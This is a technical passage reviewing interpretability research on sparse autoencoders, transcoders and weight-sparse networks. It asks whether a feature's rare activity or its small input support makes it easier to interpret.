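Turner and colleagues tried to remove the interference from an entire language model, a very small one with one layer, 256 residual dimensions and 2.9 million weights. They replaced its neurons with a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that it predicts a layer's output from its input. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output tokens.

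The expansion greatly increases the number of connections per feature. A transcoder feature has 256 encoder weights, one for each coordinate of the stream. The model has 4,096 vocabulary tokens and 1,024 positions, and each of these 5,120 inputs can reach the feature directly or through any of four attention heads. This gives 5 × 5,120, or 25,600, incoming virtual weights.

Turner and colleagues scored these weights by effectiveness, which is how much removing a weight changes the model's output probabilities, and by helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the loss. They counted a weight as interference if it was ineffective or harmful. For example, the largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" makes the model more likely to predict "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN",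 because other paths through the model almost always outweigh it.

Large connections can also cancel each other. One transcoder feature is strongly active only on line breaks in repetitive computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from position codes. These codes also affect the feature through attention, in nearly the opposite way, so their total contribution is roughly constant and the feature depends on position much less than its largest weights suggest. The weights with the most effect are the strongly negative ones from spaces and similar tokens and the slightly positive one from the line break itself. The feature therefore needs much more input from attention to become active on a space than on a line break.

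Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Both increases are small for a model whose loss was about 3.3 at the end of training. Choosing the weights to remove by size raised the loss much more. Even with 85 per cent of the 331 million virtual weights removed, about 50 million remain.

A better score might not reduce this number much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48 per cent lowered the loss on average, though many had effects too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4 per cent of the weights supply 90 per cent of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6 per cent supply 99 per cent. If the 2.4 per cent were spread evenly, each transcoder feature would keep about 620 of its 25,600 incoming connections. The real number is probably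 lower, because weights leading to features tend to be less helpful than weights leading to output tokens.

They conclude that the model is still dense when described with these features, and suspect that a different set of features would help more than better filtering. For example, a single feature for a part of speech could replace separate connections from hundreds of words. Some features in their transcoder also had several meanings, which would add connections.

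### Penalising connections at a fixed level of activity

Turner and colleagues filtered connections after training, whereas Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, penalised them during training while holding the number of active features fixed. Of the language-model experiments described here, theirs comes closest to changing one kind of sparsity without changing the other.

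They trained two TopK dictionaries together, one on the vectors *x* that a layer of neurons reads and one on the vectors *y* that it outputs. To see how the dictionaries are connected, they decode the first dictionary's features into a vector, pass it through the neurons and encode the result with the second dictionary. The Jacobian entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output feature *i* changes as input feature *j* changes. The loss is

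$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

where MSE is the mean squared error of each reconstruction. Setting λ to zero gives two ordinary dictionaries.

In the main experiment, on Pythia-410M, each dictionary has 65,536 features and *k* is 32. The full Jacobian has about 4.3 billion entries, but for each token only the 1,024 (32 × 32) entries between two active features can be non-zero, which makes the penalty practical to compute. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary dictionary.

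Exactly 32 features are active on each side with or without the penalty, so the average firing rate stays at 0.05 per cent, though the rates of individual features could still shift. The penalty greatly reduced the share of Jacobian entries above small thresholds such as 0.01, and at moderate values of λ it made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Almost all of the loss in quality was in the output dictionary. Farnik and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller Pythia models.

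A penalty on magnitudes might shrink every entry, just as an L1 penalty can shrink activations without making them sparser. The largest entries would then shrink along with the rest. Farnik and colleagues found some overall shrinkage, but the largest entries changed much less than the total, so most of the effect was concentration on fewer connections.

Automatic interpretability scores hardly changed. For these scores, a language model describes each feature from examples and then uses the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate it. The scores depend only on where a feature is active, so they don't measure how easy its connections are to understand. Farnik and colleagues examined some of the strongest connections and found them generally interpretable. In one pair, both features are active just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't", and increasing the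 input feature by 1 raises the output feature by about 0.4.

They repeated the measurements on transformers with random weights. The Jacobians were sparser in the trained models, whether or not the dictionaries were trained with the penalty, and the penalty made a larger relative difference in the trained models. This suggests that the sparse connections partly reflect something the language model has learned. Ordinary autoencoders, by contrast, had earlier received about equal interpretability scores on trained and random transformers.

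A derivative describes only small changes, so a connection with a derivative near zero could still matter for large ones. To test this, Farnik and colleagues lowered active input features by 1, a substantial change given a median value of 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of 10 million pairs, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicts. In a similar test on Pythia-70M, most exceptions occurred when the reduction switched the output feature off.

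The test covers only pairs of features that are both active. An input feature that is inactive on one token could still activate or suppress an output feature on another, and the penalty doesn't account for this. The penalty also applies to each token separately, so an output feature could depend on three input features on one token and a different three on the next. The experiment therefore shows that training can reduce the number of strong connections on a given input without reducing the number of active features, but not that each feature has few upstream inputs over all text.

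### Fixing the connections for all inputs

Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders impose this stricter limit. A cross-layer transcoder reads the stream at one layer and helps to predict the outputs of the neurons there and in all later layers. In the sparsely connected version, training also learns a mask *M* of zeros and ones, which multiplies the virtual weights entry by entry:

$$\tilde{V}_{jk} = M_{jk}\,V_{jk}$$

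A zero in the mask removes the connection on every input, so the design has separate settings for the number of features active on a token and the number of connections per feature. The masked network computes its own running approximation of the model's features, and another loss term keeps this approximation close to what the transcoders compute from the original activations. Turner and colleagues note that masking targets interference directly.

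The evidence for the method so far comes from a preliminary experiment on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but it was high even with every connection allowed, because errors accumulated from layer to layer. The researcher examined features from a run with a median of about 100 connections, and many of the features and connections seemed to make sense. For example, one feature was active on capitalised words after "of" and had 169 connections. At least one other feature had no visible pattern.

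A large share of the features were never active. The masked version had more of these features than ordinary dictionaries trained for comparison, but those had many too, so the training procedure probably had a more basic fault. The researcher doubted that the connections offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, and expected a clear gain only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

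Even 100 connections is an undercount, because it leaves out some of the ways a feature can depend on its input. Every feature could also read the token embeddings through unmasked weights, and the network copied its attention patterns from the original model.

The number of connections also depends on how specific the upstream dictionary's features are. If it has separate features for elephants, lizards, cats and hundreds of other animals, a downstream feature may need hundreds of connections where one from a general animal feature would be enough. Each specific feature is active less often than the general one, so making upstream features rarer can increase the number of connections a downstream feature needs.

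The few connections found for a feature can also be the wrong ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a Boolean toy model whose true computation is known to show that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gives the same behaviour. The upstream features the transcoder identifies therefore need not be the ones the model uses.

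### Dense weights for a target with two inputs

Masks and penalties are useful only if a few connections can replace many. A toy problem suggests that training may tend to produce dense weights even when the target depends on very few inputs. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks on the universal-AND task. There are 100 on-off inputs, of which exactly three are on at a time, and the network must compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. The network has 1,000 ReLU neurons, followed by a readout layer that takes weighted sums of their outputs. Each target is on for about 0.06 per cent of examples.

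Training produced neurons that depended on all 100 inputs. Each neuron's weights took roughly two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. The neurons were also active often. With these weights and a bias of 0.05, a neuron is active only if all three inputs that are on have positive weights, which happens about 42 per cent of the time.

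To see how the readout can recover the AND of inputs 1 and 2, we sort the neurons into four groups by their weights on those two inputs. The table gives each group's output when no other input is on.

| Group | Weights on inputs 1 and 2 | Neither input on | Only input 1 on | Only input 2 on | Both inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
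| C | −0.25, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| D | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A − B − C + D) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last row computes the AND exactly, although no group computes it by itself. The same neurons can compute the AND of another pair if the readout groups them by their weights on that pair.

Other inputs add noise. If one more input is on, it adds 0.1 to about three quarters of the neurons in each group and −0.25 to the rest. A single neuron's output may then be quite wrong, but averaging over each group gives 0, 0, 0 and 1.05 in the last row. The averages are reliable because the groups are large. Of 1,000 neurons, about 560 would be in group A and 60 in the smallest group, D.

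Newgas compared this solution with a published construction in which each neuron reads only a few inputs. With *s* inputs on, *d* neurons and *m* inputs in total, the variance of the readout error is of order

$$\frac{s^2}{d} \quad \text{for dense weights}, \qquad \frac{s}{\sqrt{d}\,\log^2 m} \quad \text{for the sparse construction}$$

Sparse weights expose each neuron to less noise but leave fewer neurons to average over. According to an approximate derivation, dense weights are more accurate in large networks as long as *s* grows more slowly than √*d*/log² *m*. Weight decay also favours dense solutions. Training produced dense solutions even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own.

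The dense solution depends on inputs being rarely active. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on, training began to find cruder solutions, especially in networks with few neurons. The networks' inputs were also simpler than a language model's, with one coordinate for each feature, and the readout had as many weights as it needed. Still, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a rare target that depends on few inputs must be computed by neurons with few inputs. A researcher who kept only a few connections per neuron would lose the averaging that makes the computation work.

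### Training with almost no weights

If training tends to produce dense weights, researchers have to impose small supports. Gao and colleagues did this in the weight-sparse transformers described earlier, which they trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer entries.

To compare these models with ordinary ones, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation. For each task, they removed as many neurons and channels as they could, by fixing each at its average value, while keeping the task loss below a target. They then counted the remaining connections. The circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same overall language-modelling loss.

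The circuit for closing quotations uses only nine of the 41 connections that its neurons and attention channels have. One neuron is active on any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the quotation, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The other 32 connections are unnecessary for this task but may matter on other text. All other weights are exactly zero, so the count of 41 is complete and doesn't depend on a threshold.

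Other circuits were less isolated. The main channels that count nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. The channels that track whether a variable is a set or a string have 100 such connections. Gao and colleagues thought it would be difficult to trace either circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other uses.

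The activations in the residual stream became sparser as the weights did, but this is not enough to show that small supports cause rare activity. Gao and colleagues also imposed mild activation sparsity directly on the values read from or written to the stream, though not on the stream itself. In addition, they measured the stream's sparseness by kurtosis, which depends on the axes. A feature spread over many coordinates takes more nonzero weights to read or write, so sparse weights encourage features to line up with the axes. This alone can raise the kurtosis of the coordinates, even if every feature is active as often as before.

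*The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, a forum post about this work, also discusses Jacobian sparse autoencoders as another route to sparse interactions. The post argues that the advantage of sparse weights is certainty that the interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps between the two. In one test, they changed the quotation-type channel in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. These results are preliminary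 and concern a four-layer model.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results but found evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the models' true computations. This casts more doubt on the nine connections chosen for the quotation task than on the 41, which one can read directly from the weights.

Sparse circuits may also exist in ordinary models. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced through neurons are as sparse as those traced through dictionary features. A behaviour that depends on few neurons can still involve dense weights, because each of those neurons may read from the whole residual stream.

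### What single weights contribute

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights without first choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. They then tested the best rule on new text. A good rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on the loss, leave at most one quarter for the remaining text, and apply to at most half of all positions.

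Under their strictest test, which repeats the check on ten separate samples of text, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had such a rule. Drori had trained a sparse and a dense model on simple stories, and the figures for these were 9.6 and 1.5 per cent. The figure for Pythia-70M, which is also dense, was 0.4 per cent. The story models give the best comparison of sparse and dense models because they share an architecture and training text.

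One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active mainly on numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. Some of the rules for these weights cover one-digit numbers, and others cover two-digit or three-digit numbers. The set of inputs with non-zero weights is small and fixed, but which of them matter changes from one number to the next.

The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Each rule is a short computer program that tests nearby tokens, so it can't easily describe a weight whose importance depends on meaning or distant text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their percentages as a lower bound on what such a method could find.

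Researchers studying larger models also have to decide what counts as a connection. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which compares its method with transcoders on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, counts every non-zero encoder or decoder weight of a transcoder feature as a connection. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, a transcoder feature with dense weights would have 1,536 connections by this count, even if only one upstream feature ever activated it.

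## Do rare activity or small support make a feature interpretable?

Researchers count activations and connections mainly because they want to understand what features do. An argument that leads from rare activity to understanding might run as follows:

1. The feature is active on few inputs.
2. Those inputs share a property that someone can describe, such as containing Arabic script.
3. The feature is therefore localised.
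4. It therefore depends on little, so one can understand it or edit it without considering the rest of the network.

The word "localised" changes meaning between the last two steps. The evidence is that the feature is active only on a small, describable set of inputs, but the conclusion requires its value to depend on only a small part of each input. The AND and parity examples showed that neither property implies the other. Editing a feature alone also requires that little else in the network uses it, a condition missing from the argument.

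Probably few authors, if any, make the whole argument, but some passages could lead a reader to parts of it. Sun and colleagues write that training would ideally yield features that are "both sparse and semantically meaningful". That is a fair ideal, but their own results show that a feature can be meaningful without being sparse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) test what they call a "fundamental premise", that training for reconstruction and sparsity gives directions that "correspond to meaningful concepts". Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador came closest to inferring small support from rare activity when they opened their paper by associating sparse codes with narrow receptive fields.

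Other authors distinguish rare activity from small support. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda reports separately how often features are active and how many neurons they involve. Farnik and colleagues subtitled their paper on Jacobian sparse autoencoders *Sparsify Computations, Not Just Activations*.

### Do rare features have describable inputs?

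Researchers usually test this with automatic interpretability scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether the scores would be lower for a language model that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK dictionaries on the residual streams of five versions of each:

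- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- a model with random weights but the trained token embeddings
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word has a different vector every time

The evaluation used 100 features sampled from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature and used that description to judge highlighted tokens, as in the Jacobian experiments. The score is the probability that a correctly highlighted example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly highlighted one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

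In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest Pythia sizes, the random models did worse relative to the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also list scores for randomly sampled individual features of Pythia-6.9B. The ten from layers 0 to 16 average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for random weights with trained embeddings and 0.51 for the control. Ten features are too few to measure the gap between 0.92 and 0.83, but the control is clearly lower.

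Each dictionary for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 features, of which 32 are active per token, so in all five versions the average feature is active on about one token in 8,000. The control features are active as rarely as the others, but descriptions of them were useless, so rare activity alone doesn't give a feature a describable set of inputs. The control is an extreme case, though, because its features respond to noise that does not appear in the text.

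A random network can have describable features because it still assigns similar vectors to all occurrences of a word, which a dictionary can detect. At layer 16, one feature of the random network with trained embeddings is active almost only on the word "record" and scores 0.969. In the trained model, a feature at the same layer is active on many different numbers, mostly in street addresses, and scores 0.957. The scores are nearly equal, but only the second feature requires the network to combine information from several tokens.

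Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely a feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the random networks, features with a wider spread generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and also had accurate descriptions.

In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several commenters also blamed the evaluation method, because "activates on this word" is the easiest description to write and check. They cited the earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer model with random weights, which produced many single-word features and others that nobody could make sense of. One commenter suspected that dictionaries do learn features of the data rather than of the model. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't establish that dictionaries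 have found what trained models have learned, not that dictionaries miss it.

Two other papers support this caution. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines 3.5 million features from five models and finds that single-word features are concentrated in layer 0, so a score that rewards them provides little information about deeper layers. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that scores based on descriptions mix the quality of the description with the feature's interpretability.

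Korznikov and colleagues provide a better test of rarity, because they changed the features without adding noise to the model. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 160 active per token. In one version, they fixed every encoder direction at random and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. A language model then used a description of each feature to sort passages into those that activate it and those that don't. Only about 30 per cent of the features with random encoders scored above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). Features from an ordinary dictionary averaged 0.90.

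Features in both dictionaries fired about 0.2 per cent of the time on average. A random encoder reads from all 2,304 coordinates of the residual stream, as most trained encoders probably do. The difference in scores must therefore come from the directions the encoders read, not from how rarely the features are active or how many coordinates they use.

Korznikov and colleagues also emphasise that the average score was still 0.88 when they required each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. But the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, could still learn freely, and a cosine of 0.8 allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. The near-equal scores are therefore weak evidence that learning makes no difference. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of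 sparse autoencoders in general.

They also tested whether dictionaries find the right features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. An average of 20 features were present at a time, and some were much rarer than others. Three of the four training methods recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43 per cent. All four mostly found the most common features and missed the rare ones.

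Even if a feature's inputs share a property, it may not be the one that interests the researcher. Ma and colleagues show how an L1 penalty can cause this. Suppose that passages of reasoning always produce a cue of strength 1 along one direction, perhaps from the word "wait". They also produce a component that varies with the wording and has about the same total length, but is spread over 100 directions, with a typical value of 0.1 on each. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.6, the best code moves each value 0.3 towards zero and drops any value whose magnitude is below 0.3. The cue keeps a strength of 0.7, while the other component keeps less than 0.3 per cent of its squared length.

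The resulting feature is easy to describe and separates reasoning from other text, but it does so by detecting the cue. In the model, the dictionary has exactly these 101 directions, all at right angles, so the model shows how such a mistake can happen but not how often.

### Can a frequently active feature be interpretable?

If interpretability required rare activity, features active on more than 10 per cent of tokens would have no describable role. Sun and colleagues first checked whether these features were errors in training the dictionary. Using a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by its frequently active features from the model's activations, then trained a new dictionary on the result. The new dictionary had far fewer frequently active features. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of rarer features didn't have this effect, so the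 frequent activity reflects something in the model.

Many of these features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A dictionary feature's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is present on every token, one member of the pair can be active about half the time.

Position in the text is one such quantity. Sun and colleagues found features that track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The model may need this information on every token, for instance to predict when a sentence will end, so there is no reason to expect these features to be rarely active.

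Some frequently active features are easier to understand from their effects than from the tokens on which they are active. For example, 98 of the 100 output tokens that the "R" feature affects most begin with the letter R. A pair of other features closely tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. When Sun and colleagues removed this pair from the residual stream, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the model's normalisation step fixed, which suggests that the pair works partly by changing the scale of the whole vector.

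Other features have no single description. Some pairs of features in the middle layers seem to track whichever topics the current text covers. In one passage a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one feature of a pair and had a language model judge which topic the continuation matched. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when the examples of each topic came from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts.

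Frequently active features can therefore be interpretable, although many are hard to interpret from their activity alone. Very rarely active features can be just as hard to interpret. Thousands of features in Nanda's dictionary were each active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he could not explain the encoder direction they shared.

### Does a small support make a feature easier to understand?

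The argument that small support makes a feature interpretable is stronger. A feature that depends on five on-off inputs has only 32 possible input patterns, so a researcher can test them all and know exactly what the feature does. A feature that depends on 32,000 such inputs has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ patterns, which is too many to test, so a researcher can know exactly what it does only if it follows some simpler rule.

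The average brightness of a 200 by 160 pixel image depends on all 32,000 pixels, but one sentence describes it, and the effect of any edit is easy to predict. For example, brightening the top half of the image by 0.1 raises the average by 0.05. A weighted average with 32,000 unrelated weights has the same support, but describing it exactly takes 32,000 numbers. A small support therefore limits how complicated a feature can be, but a feature with a large support may be simple or complicated.

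The limit weakens quickly as the number of bits grows. A feature that depends on ten bits has 1,024 possible input patterns, and one that depends on 20 has more than a million. Even ten bits can be difficult to interpret. Parity, for example, is active when an odd number of bits are on. With ten bits, it is active on 512 patterns, and each bit is on in exactly half of them, so the active examples have no single bit in common. Knowing nine of the bits doesn't help to predict the output. A researcher who tested all 1,024 patterns could predict the feature perfectly and still not notice that it depends only on whether the number of bits that are on is odd.

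Most features of ten bits have no such rule. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ different on-off features of ten bits, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits. So fewer than one feature in 16 million can have a description much shorter than its full table.

Rare activity makes a feature with small support easier to describe. If a feature depends on ten fair bits and is active on about 1 per cent of inputs, it is active on only about ten of the 1,024 possible patterns of those bits, and listing them describes it completely. Neither property alone guarantees such a short list. The parity of ten bits has a support of ten but is active on 512 patterns, and a rarely active feature could depend on thousands of bits.

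Experiments on language models haven't shown that smaller supports improve interpretability scores, though these scores reflect only where a feature is active. Penalising connections left the scores almost unchanged in Jacobian sparse autoencoders, and features restricted to seven coordinates received lower coherence ratings in the Expander experiments.

### Networks certified as interpretable

Ghoukasian and Kratsios use small supports to build networks whose parts have exact logical meanings. Their method, called MACCHIATO, learns a rule for on-off inputs from examples of its output. It starts with a prediction of 0 for every input and then improves the prediction in stages:

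1. It finds the bits that most influence the remaining errors and keeps at most *K* of them.
2. It groups the examples by their values on those bits and records whether most of the predictions in each group are wrong.
3. A program called Espresso turns this small table into a formula that joins several ANDs with ORs.
4. The method reverses the current prediction wherever the formula gives 1, which is the same as combining the two by exclusive-or (XOR).

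After up to 20 stages in the experiments, the method converts the formulas into a network of ReLU neurons that gives exactly the same answers. For example, if *s* is the number of stages that output 1, the XOR of two stages is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$$

This gives 0 when *s* is 0, 1 when *s* is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when *s* is 2.

The certificate specifies which bits each stage reads, which formula it computes and which neurons carry out each operation. It does not imply that every neuron has a meaning of its own. The neurons that compute the final XOR read the outputs of all the stages, so a certified network can contain neurons with many inputs. These neurons are easy to understand because they count their inputs.

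The certificate guarantees what the network computes, but a person may still find the computation hard to follow. A stage that reads six bits can need as many as 32 ANDs even in its shortest form. Each stage can also reverse the result of all the others, so a person needs to know every stage to predict the final answer. Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested networks that had to learn random tables, which usually had no simple rule to find.

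Ghoukasian and Kratsios also made interpretability depend on which operations are allowed. They left out majority votes because English has no simple word for them, as it does for "and" and "or". They cite evidence that people check "more than half" more slowly and less accurately than "all" or "some". But writing a majority vote of 11 bits with ANDs and ORs in this two-step form takes 462 ANDs of six bits each, which is surely harder to follow than "more than half are on".

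Limiting each stage to a few bits improved accuracy on some tasks and reduced it on others. In one experiment, the rule depended on eight of 15 bits, each stage could read eight bits, and there were 1,000 training examples. The certified network was right on 99.3 per cent of inputs, compared with 72.7 per cent for an ordinary network of the same size. In another experiment, the rule also depended on eight bits, but each stage could read only six. Even when trained on every possible input, the certified network reached 91.8 per cent, while the ordinary network reached 100 per cent.

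The certificate applies only to on-off inputs, so it doesn't cover features computed from the continuous values of a residual stream. Further training of the network may also invalidate it.

### What each property allows one to infer

The two properties help with different tasks.

| Task | Rare activity | Small support |
|---|---|---|
| Finding examples | There are few enough active inputs to read them all | One can construct an input for every case |
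| Predicting side effects of removing the feature | Limits how often removal has a direct effect | No help, because side effects depend on what reads the feature |
| Tracing causes | No help | Gives a complete list of possible direct causes |
| Predicting behaviour on new data | Gives the firing rate, if the new data are similar | Gives exact predictions, if one has tested every case |

Reading all of a feature's examples is realistic only if the feature is rare. A feature active on one token in 10,000 has about 100 examples in a million tokens, while the "R" feature has about 160,000.

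Removing a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 directly affects only those tokens, but attention can carry the change to later ones. If its activations are independent, the feature has a 63 per cent chance of being active at least once in a text of 1,000 tokens. If the feature's decoder direction is instead added to every token, the firing rate does not limit the effects.

Korznikov and colleagues measured side effects. They altered a model's activations so that it would, for example, place Paris in Japan, then checked whether it still gave the right language for Paris. The score averages success at making the intended change and at leaving other facts unchanged. An ordinary dictionary scored 0.72, and one with decoder directions held close to random values scored 0.73. The features in both were rarely active, but the method learned which set of features to swap between two cities,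 so a high score doesn't show that one can edit a single feature without side effects.

Ma and colleagues' experiments show that it is risky to predict a feature's behaviour from the examples that activate it most strongly. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning, stay mostly inactive on other text with similar wording and keep its value when the same reasoning is paraphrased. If inserted words had not activated a feature, a language model guessed what the feature detected and tried to write counterexamples. The model wrote text that contained no reasoning but activated the features, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not activate them. No feature met all the requirements in any of the 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

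A small support gives exact predictions only if the other weights are zero, not just small, and the tests cover the values the inputs will take. A finite table can't list every combination of values for five real-valued inputs, so tests can only sample them.

### Small changes spread over many inputs

The size of a feature's support also affects how easily small changes to its input can switch it on or off. Suppose an encoder direction has length one and equal magnitude on *s* coordinates, so each weight is 1/√*s* or −1/√*s*. If someone changes each coordinate by at most *e*, the largest possible shift in the weighted sum is

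$$s \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{s}} \times e = e\sqrt{s}$$

The shift is largest when every change has the same sign as its weight. It is then *e* for a feature of one coordinate, 64*e* for a feature of 4,096 equally weighted coordinates, and about 36*e* for a random direction in 2,048 dimensions, whose weights are unequal.

The earlier threshold neurons had a bias of −3 and weights of length one. If the weighted sum starts at 0, the neuron with one input needs a change of more than 3 in that input to become active. The neuron with 4,096 inputs needs a change of about 0.047 in each. An active neuron's weighted sum averages only about 0.28 above the threshold, so switching it off takes a smaller change, typically about 0.28 in the single input or 0.0044 in each of the 4,096.

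These shifts require someone to choose the sign of every change. If each coordinate instead moves up or down by *e* at random, the typical shift is *e* regardless of the number of coordinates.

The result also depends on limiting each coordinate separately. Suppose the limit applies to the length of the whole change δ instead, so that ‖δ‖ is at most *e*. Then

$$|w \cdot \delta| \le \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert \delta \rVert \le e$$

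The largest possible shift is *e* whether the feature depends on one coordinate or 4,096. Changing each of 4,096 coordinates by about 0.047 gives a vector of length 3, the same length as a change of 3 in one coordinate.

A separate limit on each coordinate makes sense for pixels, since a small change to every pixel may be invisible. It makes less sense for a residual stream, because rotating the axes can turn many small changes into one large one. Rotation doesn't affect the overall length of the change. If we limit that length instead, a feature that depends on every coordinate is no easier to disturb than one that depends on a single coordinate.
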